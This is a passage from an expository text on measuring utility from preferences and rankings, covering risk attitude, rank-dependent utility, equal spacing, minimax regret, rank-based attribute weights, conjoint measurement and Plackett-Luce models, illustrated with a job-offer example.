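They separate the two influences by treating utility as a function of value. If that function is a straight line, risk has no influence of its own. If it bends downwards, so that each extra unit of value adds less utility, the person is relatively risk averse. For quantities such as money, they show that

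r(x) = m(x) + v′(x) · r_v,

where r is the usual measure of risk aversion, m measures how quickly extra money loses value, v′ is the value of a little more money, and r_v measures the attitude to risk that is left over.

Suppose the woman is offered an even chance of a job paying €30,000 or one paying €60,000, which averages €45,000. By her comparisons, €42,000 is halfway between the two salaries in value. If the least she would accept instead of the gamble is a certain €38,000, she gives up €7,000 compared with the average. Of that, €3,000 reflects the falling value of money to her, and €4,000 reflects her attitude to risk. If the least she would accept were €44,000, she would still be risk averse by the usual definition, because that is below the average, but relatively risk seeking, because it is above the halfway point.

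Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 against treating utilities derived from gambles as strengths of preference. According to Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, they listed this as "Fallacy 3" in their game theory textbook. The fallacy reverses the order of explanation, because the adviser gave C a utility of 0.6 based on the gambles the woman accepted. That number cannot also be independent evidence of why she accepted them. Daniel Ellsberg had made a related argument in 1954. Dyer and Sarin report that he and Peter Fishburn refused to equate such utilities with strength of preference because the theory of ranked differences does not involve risk.

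Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote about utility differences, but Wakker quotes a footnote in which they say that they use this language "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion". Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, complained that misleading statements about their theory were still appearing 45 years later. Wakker thinks their position was more open than most readers assume, because they did not rule out an account of utility without risk, though they had none to offer.

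John Harsanyi argued that the two measures ought to agree, so that a person's preferences between lotteries depend only on how strongly they feel about the outcomes. One defense of this view is that the woman will end up in one job, whatever the lottery. If the chances are fair and she knows them, it is hard to see what should matter besides how good each job would be for her and how likely she is to get it. If so, she should prefer an even chance of A or E to an even chance of B or D exactly when A is further above B than D is above E.

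Dyer and Sarin cite a result by Sarin that this principle holds if and only if the person's ranking of differences in one possible state of the world doesn't depend on what they would get in the others. Suppose a coin toss decides which job the woman gets. She has to judge whether, on heads, moving from D to C would be a greater improvement than moving from B to A. Her answer must be the same whether tails would give her A or E. But it might change, because if tails would give her E, she might care more about making sure that heads gives her something decent. The condition does not follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so she could violate it and still maximise expected utility. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, also give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two functions to match, apart from their zero and unit.

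The difference matters when an adviser measures strength in one way and uses it in another. Suppose the woman says that C is halfway between E and A, and the adviser puts 0.5 into an expected-utility calculation. C for sure and an even gamble between A and E then have the same expected utility, even though her answers about gambles show that she clearly prefers C.

### Attempts to get back to one utility

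By the 1950s, most economists accepted utilities derived from gambles only as a tool for predicting choices between gambles. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that cardinal utility under certainty was "a meaningless concept anyway". Wakker considers this too restrictive. He compares utility with mass, which became central to physics only when scientists found that measuring it in different ways and settings gave the same answer. He argues that if utility is to play a similar role in the social sciences, a single notion should apply with and without risk.

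He therefore objects to keeping value and utility as separate functions. Some of the measured differences between them may come from errors, unstable preferences or the method of questioning. Because the two-function approach keeps expected utility, it also fails to explain well-known patterns of choice that violate that theory. His most basic objection is one he shares with the ordinalists, who also doubt that anyone can observe the value function.

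Wakker's alternative keeps a single utility function and represents the attitude to risk by adjusting the probabilities. Suppose C has a utility of 0.5 for the woman in every setting, but she treats a 60% chance of her best outcome as if it were 50%. She will then find C as good as the 60% gamble. The adviser cannot tell from that one answer whether to adjust the utility or the probability.

Early versions of this idea changed the probability of each outcome separately, which could lead people to choose a dominated lottery. Suppose someone treats a 10% chance as 15% and a 20% chance as 22%. Replacing a 20% chance of A with a 10% chance of A and a 10% chance of something slightly worse would raise the total weight from 22% to 30%, so the worse lottery could look better. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, avoids this by changing the chance of getting a given outcome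 or anything better. In the notation used earlier for gaps, a lottery P is worth

uₙ + w(P₁)g₁ + w(P₂)g₂ + … + w(Pₙ₋₁)gₙ₋₁,

where w is an increasing function that turns each chance into a weight. A lottery that dominates another still wins, whatever the gaps, so the adviser's earlier conclusions from dominance survive. Choices that dominance leaves open now depend on w as well as the gaps.

Wakker acknowledges that it is ad hoc for an outcome's weight to stay the same while its value changes, then jump when the outcome overtakes another in the ranking. He also said in 1994 that the theory did not yet have very convincing empirical support.

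Abdellaoui and colleagues later tested whether the two kinds of strength agree once one allows for weighted probabilities. They interviewed 50 French students and dropped three whose answers were erratic. In the first task, a student compared two gambles. One gave a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. The other gave a one-third chance of a larger amount, t₁, and otherwise only 1,000. The researchers adjusted t₁ until the student liked both equally. In terms of weights and utilities, this means that

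w(⅓) × [u(t₁) − u(5,000)] = (1 − w(⅓)) × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

They then replaced 5,000 with t₁ and looked for the next amount, t₂. The right-hand side hadn't changed, so the step from t₁ to t₂ had to be worth as much as the step from 5,000 to t₁, however the student weighted probabilities. Six rounds produced a series of steps of equal value, and the final amount averaged about 26,000 francs.

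In the second task, which involved no gambles, students named the amount that would make the next improvement feel as strong as the one from 5,000 to t₁, then did the same for each further step. The average amounts in the two tasks did not differ significantly at any step. Students may have used the same rule of thumb for both tasks, so to check this, the researchers also had 34 of them name sure amounts that they liked as much as particular gambles. Gambles with a one-third chance of the larger prize gave utilities similar to those from the first two tasks. Gambles with a two-thirds chance gave significantly different utilities under expected utility, but the difference disappeared when the researchers treated the two-thirds chance as 51%, a typical figure from earlier studies.

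The results support, but don't prove, the idea that people have one scale of strength, which expected utility distorts by ignoring how people weight probabilities. A sample of 47 students could have missed a modest difference, the money was hypothetical, and the researchers took the probability weights from other people's data instead of measuring each student's own. They also tried a method in which students adjusted the probability instead of the amount. Its results disagreed with the others under expected utility, and allowing for the weights increased the disagreement. The researchers suggest this may reflect a known bias in questions of that type.

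*The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a 1997 field study, found instead that the two were distinct. It measured both in 253 farmers facing uncertain prices, in two consecutive years. Abdellaoui and colleagues explain such findings by arguing that earlier studies comparing the two usually assumed expected utility, so any weighting of probabilities would have looked like a difference between utility and strength of preference. Even if they are right, an adviser who wants to use the woman's judgments of strength to choose between gambles would also have to find out how she weights probabilities.

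## Assigning utilities from the order alone

Sometimes an adviser needs a number for every offer but has only the ranking. Abbas, in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, lists several ways this can happen. A client may be too ill or too short of time to answer more questions, or may not want to. A group may agree on an order but not on values. A bidder may have to guess at a rival's preferences. The adviser can write down a utility function that fits the order, but the ranking does not give the size of the gaps in utility between offers. The adviser has to set those gaps by a convention, and different conventions can lead to different decisions.

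### The functions that fit

Set A's utility to 1 and E's to 0, and call the other three b, c and d. The woman's ranking requires only that

1 > b > c > d > 0.

Three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 come out in this order one time in six, so the ranking rules out five sixths of the possible combinations. Abbas gives the remaining fraction for K outcomes as 1/(K − 2)!, which is one in 40,320 for ten outcomes. All of this information concerns how the utilities compare with one another, so C's utility on its own could still be almost anything between 0 and 1.

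The same set is simpler to describe using the gaps, which can be any four positive numbers that add up to 1. In the extreme cases, one gap covers the whole distance from E to A and the other three shrink to zero. Sarabando and Dias, in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, treat these cases as the corners of the set.

| Where the whole distance lies | A | B | C | D | E | Even chance of A or E |
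|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Between B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Between C and D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Between D and E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The corners contain ties, so none of them represents her strict ranking, but functions that do can come as close to the corners as we like. Every function that represents her ranking is an average of the four corners, weighted by her gaps.

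### Equal spacing

The simplest convention is to make all the gaps equal. The outcome in place r of n then has utility

(n − r) / (n − 1),

which gives the five offers 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The Borda count spaces its points in the same way.

Abbas defends this by comparing gaps to probabilities, which also cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Pierre-Simon Laplace's principle of insufficient reason is to give each possible result of an uncertain event the same probability unless information suggests otherwise. Abbas applies this principle to gaps. If the adviser made the gap between A and B larger than the others, that would imply that he or she knew something about the woman that is not in her ranking.

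He also connects equal spacing to entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For gaps it is

H = −(g₁ log g₁ + g₂ log g₂ + … + gₙ₋₁ log gₙ₋₁).

With natural logarithms, four equal gaps have an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible. The two functions contrasted earlier, one with four good offers and the other with a single dream job, both have an entropy of 0.94. Entropy is useful when the adviser knows a little more than the order. If the woman has said that C's utility is 0.6, the function with the highest entropy splits the ranges above and below C in half, putting B at 0.8 and D at 0.3.

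Equal spacing is also the average of all the functions that fit, if every one is equally likely. The four gaps must add up to 1, and nothing distinguishes one from another, so each averages 1/4. Averaging the corners gives the same result. B has a utility of 1 in three of the four corners and 0 in the other, so its average is 3/4.

Individual functions in the set can differ widely from the average. Drawing one at random is equivalent to picking three random numbers between 0 and 1 and giving the largest to B, the middle one to C and the smallest to D. C's utility is then between 0.4 and 0.6 only about 30% of the time, and 90% of the time it is between about 0.14 and 0.86.

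With equal spacing, C for sure and an even chance of A or E both have an expected utility of 0.5. This tie comes from C's position in the middle of the list and is not evidence that the woman would find the two equally good. Adding an outcome to the list can break the tie in either direction without changing how much she likes A, C or E. If the adviser had kept employer C's lower-paid contract on the list, it would come just below C, making six outcomes with gaps of 0.2. C would then have a utility of 0.6, and she should take C. If a sixth offer had instead come between A and B, C would have a utility of 0.4, and she should wait for A.

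Describing the outcomes differently can also change the utilities assigned to them. Suppose five jobs differ only in pay, at €30,000, €32,000, €34,000, €36,000 and €60,000. Equal spacing gives the middle job a utility of 0.5. Abbas also applies maximum entropy to a continuous range of money, which makes utility rise in a straight line from the lowest amount to the highest and gives €34,000 a utility of 0.13. The adviser has no more reason to space the ranks equally than to give each extra euro the same utility.

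### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian adviser starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each utility function the woman might have, and revises it as she answers questions. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses this approach for software that makes decisions on someone's behalf. Because expected utility is a weighted sum, the adviser needs only each outcome's average utility to find the best option.

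Suppose the adviser starts by considering every combination of b, c and d equally likely. The woman's ranking rules out five sixths of them and leaves the rest equally likely, so the averages are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and C again ties with the gamble. Many other priors lead to the same averages, including any that treats the four gaps alike.

An adviser with experience of similar clients might not consider the two functions equally likely. Suppose every past client had one of them, with C at either 0.8 or 0.2. If 80% had the first, C's average utility is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the adviser should recommend C. If only 30% had the first, the average is 0.38, and the adviser should recommend waiting for A. The client's ranking fits both functions equally well, so it does not change these percentages, and the adviser's beliefs about the relative sizes of the gaps between her utilities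 still come entirely from the prior.

Still, unlike equal spacing, a prior lets the adviser allow for mistakes in the ranking, as Boutilier does for answers to standard gambles. If there is a 10% chance that she really prefers C to B, and the gaps are otherwise treated alike, C's average utility rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.525, just enough to beat the gamble.

The adviser can also estimate whether another question is worth asking. With the uniform prior, choosing either C or the gamble without asking gives an expected utility of 0.5. If the adviser first asks which she prefers, the expected utility rises to about 0.59. Boutilier weighs this kind of gain against burdens such as the time and effort of answering. An adviser who was already fairly sure that C's utility was close to 0.5 would gain less by asking, even if C's average utility were the same.

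Averaging different utility functions makes sense only if they are on comparable scales, as Boutilier acknowledges in a footnote. Setting A to 1 and E to 0 in every function treats the distance between them as equally important in each. If the two contrasting functions are equally likely, choosing C over the gamble on this scale gains 0.3 under one and loses 0.3 under the other, so the options tie. But the zero and unit of each function are arbitrary, so the adviser could instead set the gap between D and E to 1 in both. Choosing C would then gain about 0.43 under the first function and lose 3 under the second, and the gamble would look much better.

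### Minimising the maximum regret

An adviser who does not want to invent probabilities can keep the whole set of functions and look for the choice that could go least badly wrong. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, define the regret of an option d under a utility function u as

R(d, u) = expected utility of the best available option − expected utility of d,

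with both calculated using u. The maximum regret of d is the largest value of R(d, u) over all the functions that fit what the person has said. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Wang and Boutilier describe it as guarding against an adversary who picks the true utility function after the decision.

Their method finds the maximum regret by solving a linear programme for each ordered pair of options. With a ranking, the largest regret always occurs at one of the corners, so the adviser can read it from the same table of differences that showed whether one lottery dominated another. For C against the even gamble, the differences in the chance of a top-1, top-2, top-3 and top-4 outcome were −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. She could lose up to 0.5 either way, by choosing C if it is barely better than E, or by gambling if C is almost as good as A.

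A maximum regret of 0.5 means that either choice could leave her worse off than the other by half the difference in utility between her worst and best offers. The adviser could halve this maximum by tossing a coin to decide between them. Before the toss, her expected utility is 0.25 + 0.5c, which is never more than 0.25 below that of the better option.

Minimax regret and equal spacing give the same result for C, but they can give different results for the other offers. The gamble in each row of the table gives either A or E.

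| Options | Expected utilities with equal spacing | Better option with equal spacing | Maximum regrets | Option with the smaller maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, or a 50% chance of A | 0.5 and 0.5 | Tie | 0.5 and 0.5 | Tie |
| B, or a 60% chance of A | 0.75 and 0.6 | B | 0.6 and 0.4 | Gamble |
| D, or a 40% chance of A | 0.25 and 0.4 | Gamble | 0.4 and 0.6 | D |

These results look odd because they don't depend on where B and D come in the list. The utilities of B, C and D all range from just above 0 to just below 1, and only the ends of that range affect the maximum regret in these choices. Minimax regret does follow the order when the choice is directly between two offers, so choosing B over C has a maximum regret of zero.

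Minimax regret guarantees that she cannot lose more than the stated amount, whatever her true utilities are, and Wang and Boutilier note that more information can never raise the smallest maximum regret. But the worst cases are often hard to believe. The adviser gambles instead of taking B because her second choice out of five might be hardly better than her last. An adviser who has any evidence that this is unlikely would do better to use it. The guarantee also depends on the scale, as the Bayesian's averages do, because a regret of 0.4 under one utility function has to count the same as 0.4 under another.

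### Ranking attributes instead of outcomes

A related practice starts from a different ranking. Instead of ordering the job offers, the woman orders the attributes that make them better or worse, such as pay and commute. The adviser converts her ranks into weights and uses the weights to score any job. The usual model is additive. A job's value is

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is how good the job is on attribute i, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and the weights add up to 1.

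An attribute's weight in this model depends on its range as well as on how much she cares about it. If every job pays between €40,000 and €40,500, pay should have a small weight even if money matters a great deal to her. So the adviser should ask her to imagine a job with the worst level of every attribute, then ask which attribute she would most want to raise to its best level, which she would raise next, and so on. This is better than asking which attribute is most important in general.

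Her answers show that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ, and three well-known formulas turn this order into numbers. Rank-order centroid weights, or ROC weights, are the average of all the weights that fit the order:

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

Rank-sum weights fall in equal steps:

wᵢ = (n + 1 − i) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

Rank-reciprocal weights make the second attribute half as important as the first, the third a third as important, and so on:

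wᵢ = (1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, propose a compromise called the sum-reciprocal method. It adds 1/i to (n + 1 − i)/n for the attribute ranked i-th of n, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Rank of attribute | Rank-order centroid | Rank sum | Rank reciprocal | Sum reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
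| 1 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.438 | 0.379 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.177 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.088 | 0.076 |

Suppose she ranks the attributes as pay, commute, manager, contract and city. Job G has the best pay and the best contract but is worst on everything else, and job H is the reverse. With ROC weights, G scores 0.457 + 0.090 = 0.547 and H scores 0.453, so G wins. With rank-sum weights, G scores 0.467, so H wins.

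ROC weights and equally spaced utilities both come from averaging all the values consistent with an order, but the weights fall steeply and the utilities evenly because the person has ranked different things. Ranking attributes orders the weights themselves, so the first must be at least as large as the second, whereas ranking outcomes doesn't show which gap between utilities is larger. An adviser who used the five ROC weights as utilities for offers A to E would make a serious mistake. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weights put C at 0.28, so the adviser would tell her to turn C down for the even gamble without any evidence that she prefers the gamble.

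### How well rank-based weights choose

In the 1970s, several researchers argued that weights hardly mattered. Howard Wainer and others had shown that equal weights often predict results, such as students' grades, almost as well as carefully estimated weights. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, replied that decisions differ from predictions. A sensible person first discards the dominated options. The remaining options tend to be good in some ways and bad in others, so choosing among them depends heavily on the weights.

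In one example, a buyer chooses among eight cars scored at random on four attributes, and four cars remain after the dominated ones are removed. With true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car scores 78.7 and the next best 65.1. Equal weights reverse the two, so the buyer loses 17.3% of the value she could have had. Knowing only that the first two attributes tie for first place and the others tie for third is enough to avoid this loss, because rank-sum weights with those ties are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, which rank the best car first.

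Stillwell and Edwards also report an unpublished 1973 analysis by David Seaver. Among 100 undominated options, scores using equal weights had a correlation of only 0.51 with the true scores. The correlation was 0.96 for scores using weights that were in the right order but otherwise wrong.

They then tested rank weights on real decisions by comparing them with weights that people had stated directly. In an evaluation of seven plans for desegregating schools in Los Angeles, scores based on rank weights correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores based on board members' stated weights, compared with 0.92 or lower for equal weights, but all the methods picked the same plan as the best. The methods differed more on six hypothetical nuclear waste sites. Kendall's tau between each method's order of the sites and the order based on experts' weights was 0.87 for rank sum, 0.73 for equal weights and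 only 0.33 for rank reciprocal. Stillwell, Seaver and Edwards compared the same methods in a 1981 paper and again favoured rank weights over equal ones.

Later researchers used simulation to test formulas that use only the order of the weights. They generated random weights and options, found the best option under those weights, and measured the percentage of cases in which a formula picked the same option, called the hit rate. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, found three such formulas "surprisingly efficacious", with ROC weights the most accurate.

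But the winner depends on how the simulation generates the true weights. Danielson and Ekenberg compared two assumptions over two million simulated decisions. Under the first, people divide 100 points among the attributes, and every division is equally likely. Under the second, people give each attribute a separate mark between 0 and 100, and the program then rescales the marks. The table shows some of the hit rates, in percent. Rank-exponent weights are rank-sum weights raised to a chosen power and then rescaled.

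| Attributes and options | True weights | ROC | Rank exponent | Rank reciprocal | Sum reciprocal | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Shared total | 84.8 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| 6 and 6 | Separate marks | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 85.1 | 67.4 |
| 12 and 12 | Shared total | 83.4 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 45.7 |
| 12 and 12 | Separate marks | 73.4 | 87.4 | 63.1 | 81.7 | 58.7 |

ROC weights perform best when people divide a fixed total among the attributes, because they are the average of the weights that the simulation generates. Marking each attribute separately produces more even weights, whose average is close to the rank-sum values. *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* reaches the same conclusion about ROC weights and derives another set for separate marks, which approaches the rank-sum weights as the number of attributes grows. Danielson and Ekenberg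 recommend their sum-reciprocal method because its hit rate changes the least between the two assumptions. They concede that nobody knows which assumption describes real people better.

*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (2023) compared the weights from eight formulas with a large sample of weights given by real people. Sum-reciprocal weights were the closest on average. A method that makes each weight 0.716 times the one before did equally well on three of the four measures. Rank-sum weights generally came next, and ROC weights did relatively poorly, despite their success in simulations. This is good evidence against using ROC weights by default, although a formula can be close to someone's weights and still pick the wrong option when two options have nearly equal scores.

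People can also make mistakes when they state weights. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated judgments that were right on average but contained random errors. At some levels of error, asking for the ratios between weights still led to better decisions than asking for their order, so numerical answers can be useful even when they are imprecise.

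Sarabando and Dias simulated an adviser who has to guess the values of the options as well as the weights. The person ranks the options separately on each attribute, and the adviser spaces the values equally. The simulations covered 5,000 problems for each combination of 5, 10 or 15 attributes and 5, 10 or 15 options.

| What the adviser knows exactly | What the adviser has only in order | Hit rate |
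|---|---|---|
| Values | Weights | 80–88% |
| Weights | Values | 77–81% |
| Nothing | Weights and values | 71–76% |

The simulations used ROC weights and drew the true weights and values from uniform distributions, which favoured both conventions. With five attributes and five options, the average loss was 0.08 when only the order of the weights and values was known, on a scale where an option with the best possible score on every attribute gets 1. The largest loss was 0.54. The averages seem to cover only the problems where the formula chose wrongly, because some of them would otherwise be inconsistent with the largest losses reported alongside them.

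In another version, the adviser knew the weights and the person also ranked the gaps between neighbouring options on each attribute, without giving any numbers. The hit rate rose to between 91% and 93%, and the average loss fell by more than half in every combination of attributes and options.

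## Inferring the gaps from attributes or from inconsistent answers

Rankings sometimes contain evidence about the gaps, so the adviser does not always have to set them by convention. The evidence can come from outcomes that combine several attributes whose values add up, or from a person ranking the same outcomes differently on different occasions. Both kinds of evidence depend on assumptions that the adviser may not be able to confirm from the rankings.

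### Comparing gaps across attributes

Suppose the woman is looking at jobs that differ only in salary and in how many days a week she can work from home. Her utility for a job is the sum of a value for its salary, s, and a value for its days at home, h. If she prefers €50,000 with one day at home to €45,000 with two, then

s(50,000) + h(1) > s(45,000) + h(2),

and rearranging gives

s(50,000) − s(45,000) > h(2) − h(1).

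So she values the raise from €45,000 to €50,000 more than a second day at home. She has only said which job she prefers, but because each job is better in one way, we can infer which of the two gaps matters more to her.

The adviser can also use days at home to compare two raises. Suppose another client gives the same answer, but prefers €40,000 with two days to €45,000 with one. He values the second day less than the raise from €45,000 to €50,000 but more than the raise from €40,000 to €45,000. The raise to €50,000 is therefore the greater improvement for him, although he never compared the two raises directly.

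A longer ranking gives more of these inequalities. Suppose the woman ranks all nine combinations of three salaries and three numbers of days. Writing 50/3 for €50,000 with three days at home, her order is

50/3 ≻ 50/2 ≻ 45/3 ≻ 50/1 ≻ 45/2 ≻ 40/3 ≻ 45/1 ≻ 40/2 ≻ 40/1.

Let p be what the raise from €40,000 to €45,000 adds to her utility, and q what the raise from €45,000 to €50,000 adds. Let r be what the second day at home adds, and t what the third adds.

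| She prefers | To | So |
|---|---|---|
| 50/2 | 45/3 | q > t |
| 45/3 | 50/1 | r + t > q |
| 50/1 | 45/2 | q > r |
| 45/2 | 40/3 | p > t |
| 40/3 | 45/1 | r + t > p |
| 45/1 | 40/2 | p > r |

Because p is greater than both r and t, 2p is greater than r + t, which is greater than q, so the lower raise is worth more than half as much as the higher one. By the same reasoning, 2q is greater than p, so the lower raise is worth less than twice as much as the higher one. The value of €45,000 is therefore between one third and two thirds of the way from that of €40,000 to that of €50,000. If she had ranked only the three salaries, it could have been anywhere between the other two values.

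### What additive conjoint measurement proves

Additive conjoint measurement is a theory about when an order of combinations is enough to determine the gaps exactly. The economist Gérard Debreu proved one version in 1960, and Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved another in 1964. Luce and Tukey considered two attributes and assumed four conditions:

- The person can compare any two combinations, and her preferences are transitive.
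- Her comparisons are consistent with adding, in a sense they called cancellation. For example, if she finds 50/2 at least as good as 45/3, and 45/1 at least as good as 40/2, she must find 50/1 at least as good as 40/3.
- For any change in one attribute, some change in the other exactly makes up for it.
- No improvement is infinitely greater than another, so enough small raises add up to any large one.

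The cancellation condition follows from adding the two inequalities and removing the terms that appear on both sides. An adviser can use it to test the additive model. If the woman had ranked 40/3 above 50/1 and kept her other rankings the same, no values for salary and days at home could have been added to produce her order.

Debreu assumed that each attribute varies continuously and that preferences are continuous. When three or more attributes matter to the person, these assumptions let him replace the cancellation condition with independence, which means that her preferences over any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others.

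Under these conditions, there are values s for salary and h for days at home whose sums rank every combination as she does. Any other values that work have the form a·s + b and a·h + c, with the same positive number a in both. Salary and days at home therefore share a unit, so the adviser can work out the ratio of one gap to another, even when one comes from a raise and the other from an extra day at home.

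To find the gaps, the adviser looks for combinations that the woman likes equally. Suppose she finds €43,000 with one day at home just as good as €40,000 with two, and €47,000 with one day just as good as €43,000 with two. The raises from €40,000 to €43,000 and from €43,000 to €47,000 are then worth the same to her, because each is worth as much as a second day at home. The adviser can use a smaller change, such as one extra hour at home, to divide the salary scale into finer steps.

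Her ranking of nine jobs contains no such ties. It shows only which combinations she prefers to others, so the adviser can change the values slightly without reversing any of her preferences. Adding more salaries and numbers of days would usually narrow the range of possible values for €45,000, but no finite ranking without ties could narrow it to a single value.

The additive model can also be wrong, for example if she values days at home more when the commute is long. Even if it is right about jobs she is certain to get, its values may be wrong for choosing between lotteries, because they leave out her attitude to risk.

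### Fitting additive utilities to a ranking

UTA, a method that Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos introduced in 1982, fits an additive utility function to a ranking by linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear inequalities. Its name comes from the French *utilités additives*. It works as follows:

1. The person ranks a small set of familiar options, with ties if she likes.
2. The program divides the range of each numerical attribute into a few equal segments. It has to find the value at each dividing point, and assumes that values follow a straight line between those points.
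3. It gives the worst level of each attribute a value of zero, never lets a better level have a lower value than a worse one, and makes the values of the best levels add up to 1.
4. For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, it requires the higher option to have more utility by at least a small fixed amount. It also gives every option an error term, which it can use when no additive function fits the ranking.
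5. It finds the values that make the total error as small as possible.
6. Many sets of values may fit about equally well, so the program looks for some that are very different. It makes the weight of each attribute as large as it can in turn, without increasing the total error much, and averages the results.

With the woman's nine jobs, the total error is zero. If we ignore the small fixed amount in step 4, the raise from €40,000 to €50,000 could account for anything between half and two thirds of the distance from the worst job to the best. The program averages these two extremes to get 58%. Both extremes put €45,000 halfway between €40,000 and €50,000 in value, so the average does too. But a woman who placed it only 40% of the way up could have given the same ranking. Averaging the extremes is therefore a convention, like equal spacing, but the inequalities limit how far wrong the result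 can be.

If the total error is well above zero, the adviser should look for the cause. The person who ranked the jobs may have misplaced one, she may care about an attribute that the program leaves out, or the value of one attribute may depend on another. If the fit is good, the adviser can use the values to estimate the utility of a job she has not ranked, such as one paying €47,500 with two days at home.

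### A more flexible model of utility

The program by Zintgraf and colleagues suggests new options as a person answers. It models utilities with a Gaussian process, without assuming that they add up. This statistical model gives every possible option an estimated utility and a measure of uncertainty. It assumes that similar options have similar utilities, so each answer also changes the estimates for similar options.

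Before trying the program on people, Zintgraf and colleagues tested it on simulated users whose utilities they knew. Each user's utility was a weighted sum over the objectives, with a randomly chosen curve relating each objective to its value. The simulated users answered the same kinds of pairwise and ranking questions as the workers in the one-minute test. The program learned only from neighbouring pairs in each ranking, so both kinds of question gave it the same number of comparisons. However, only the rankings always put all the options in a single order.

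Over 100 runs with five objectives, users who ranked options found better ones in fewer steps than those who made pairwise comparisons, and were still ahead at the end. The difference was greatest when the answers were very noisy. At that noise level, however, full rankings had no significant advantage over clustering or ranking only the top few.

Zintgraf and colleagues believe that rankings did better because they let the program estimate the whole utility function more accurately. With pairwise answers, the program estimated utility well near the best option but poorly elsewhere, since it never learned how the rejected options compared with one another. Their evidence is two example runs with two objectives, in which the curve fitted to the rankings looks closer to the true one. They report no numerical error, so it is unclear how much better rankings are for estimating gaps in general.

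They also tried having the program start by assuming that utility rises linearly with every objective and that all objectives matter equally. This improved the early suggestions, but if the program kept these assumptions, its later suggestions were worse than if it had never made them. Dropping the assumptions after five questions solved the problem.

The program allows for random error in every comparison, so it can also use contradictory answers. If someone puts B above C and later C above B, this is evidence that the gap between them is small.

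### Measuring gaps by how often answers change

Changes in the woman's answers when the adviser repeated the ranking query were a sign of poor data, but such changes can also be used to measure gaps. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people's judgments draw on an underlying scale but contain random errors, so the closer two items are on the scale, the more often people put them in the wrong order. A researcher can therefore estimate the distance between two items from how often people reverse them.

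The Plackett–Luce model, also called the rank-ordered logit, applies this idea to complete rankings. Zhao and colleagues use it to model how people rank hotels, with utilities that depend on attributes such as price. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. Give each offer a score W, equal to exp(u), where u is its utility. The probability that the woman ranks her offers A, B, C, D, E is then

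W(A) / [W(A) + W(B) + W(C) + W(D) + W(E)]
× W(B) / [W(B) + W(C) + W(D) + W(E)]
× W(C) / [W(C) + W(D) + W(E)]
× W(D) / [W(D) + W(E)].

The first line is the chance that she picks A as the best of all five, the second is the chance that she picks B as the best of the other four, and so on. For just two offers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)])).

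Solving for the gap gives

u(A) − u(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If she puts A above B 90% of the time, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If she puts B above C 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap between A and B is therefore about 5.4 times the gap between B and C.

These gaps are in units of noise. If the woman answered more carelessly, all her percentages would move towards 50% and all the estimated gaps would shrink, even though she liked the jobs as much as before. The ratio of 5.4 would stay the same, provided her carelessness affected every comparison equally. If A and B were easy to compare because they differed in only one respect, she would make fewer mistakes about them, and the model would overestimate the gap between them.

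The adviser can check the model against her other answers. Gaps add up, so the model predicts a gap of 2.60 between A and C, which means she should put A above C about 93% of the time. If she does so only 80% of the time, something is wrong with the model.

The result also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. If the errors follow a bell curve, as in the Gaussian process, the same 90% and 60% give a ratio of 5.1. The choice of curve matters more when answers are nearly unanimous. If A beat B 99.9% of the time, the ratio would be 17 under the Plackett–Luce model and 12 under the bell curve.

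In practice, these percentages are hard to get from one person. Suppose the adviser asked the woman to compare B and C 20 times, and she had a 60% chance of choosing B each time. C would still have almost a one-in-four chance of winning ten or more comparisons, which would put it level with B or above it. The 20 answers also wouldn't be independent if she remembered the earlier ones.

### Why a consistent person gives no estimate

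If the woman always gives the same ranking, the model cannot find her gaps. The usual way to fit it is to choose the utilities that make the observed ranking most probable. For the order A, B, C, D, E, this gives the following:

| Size of each gap | Probability of her ranking |
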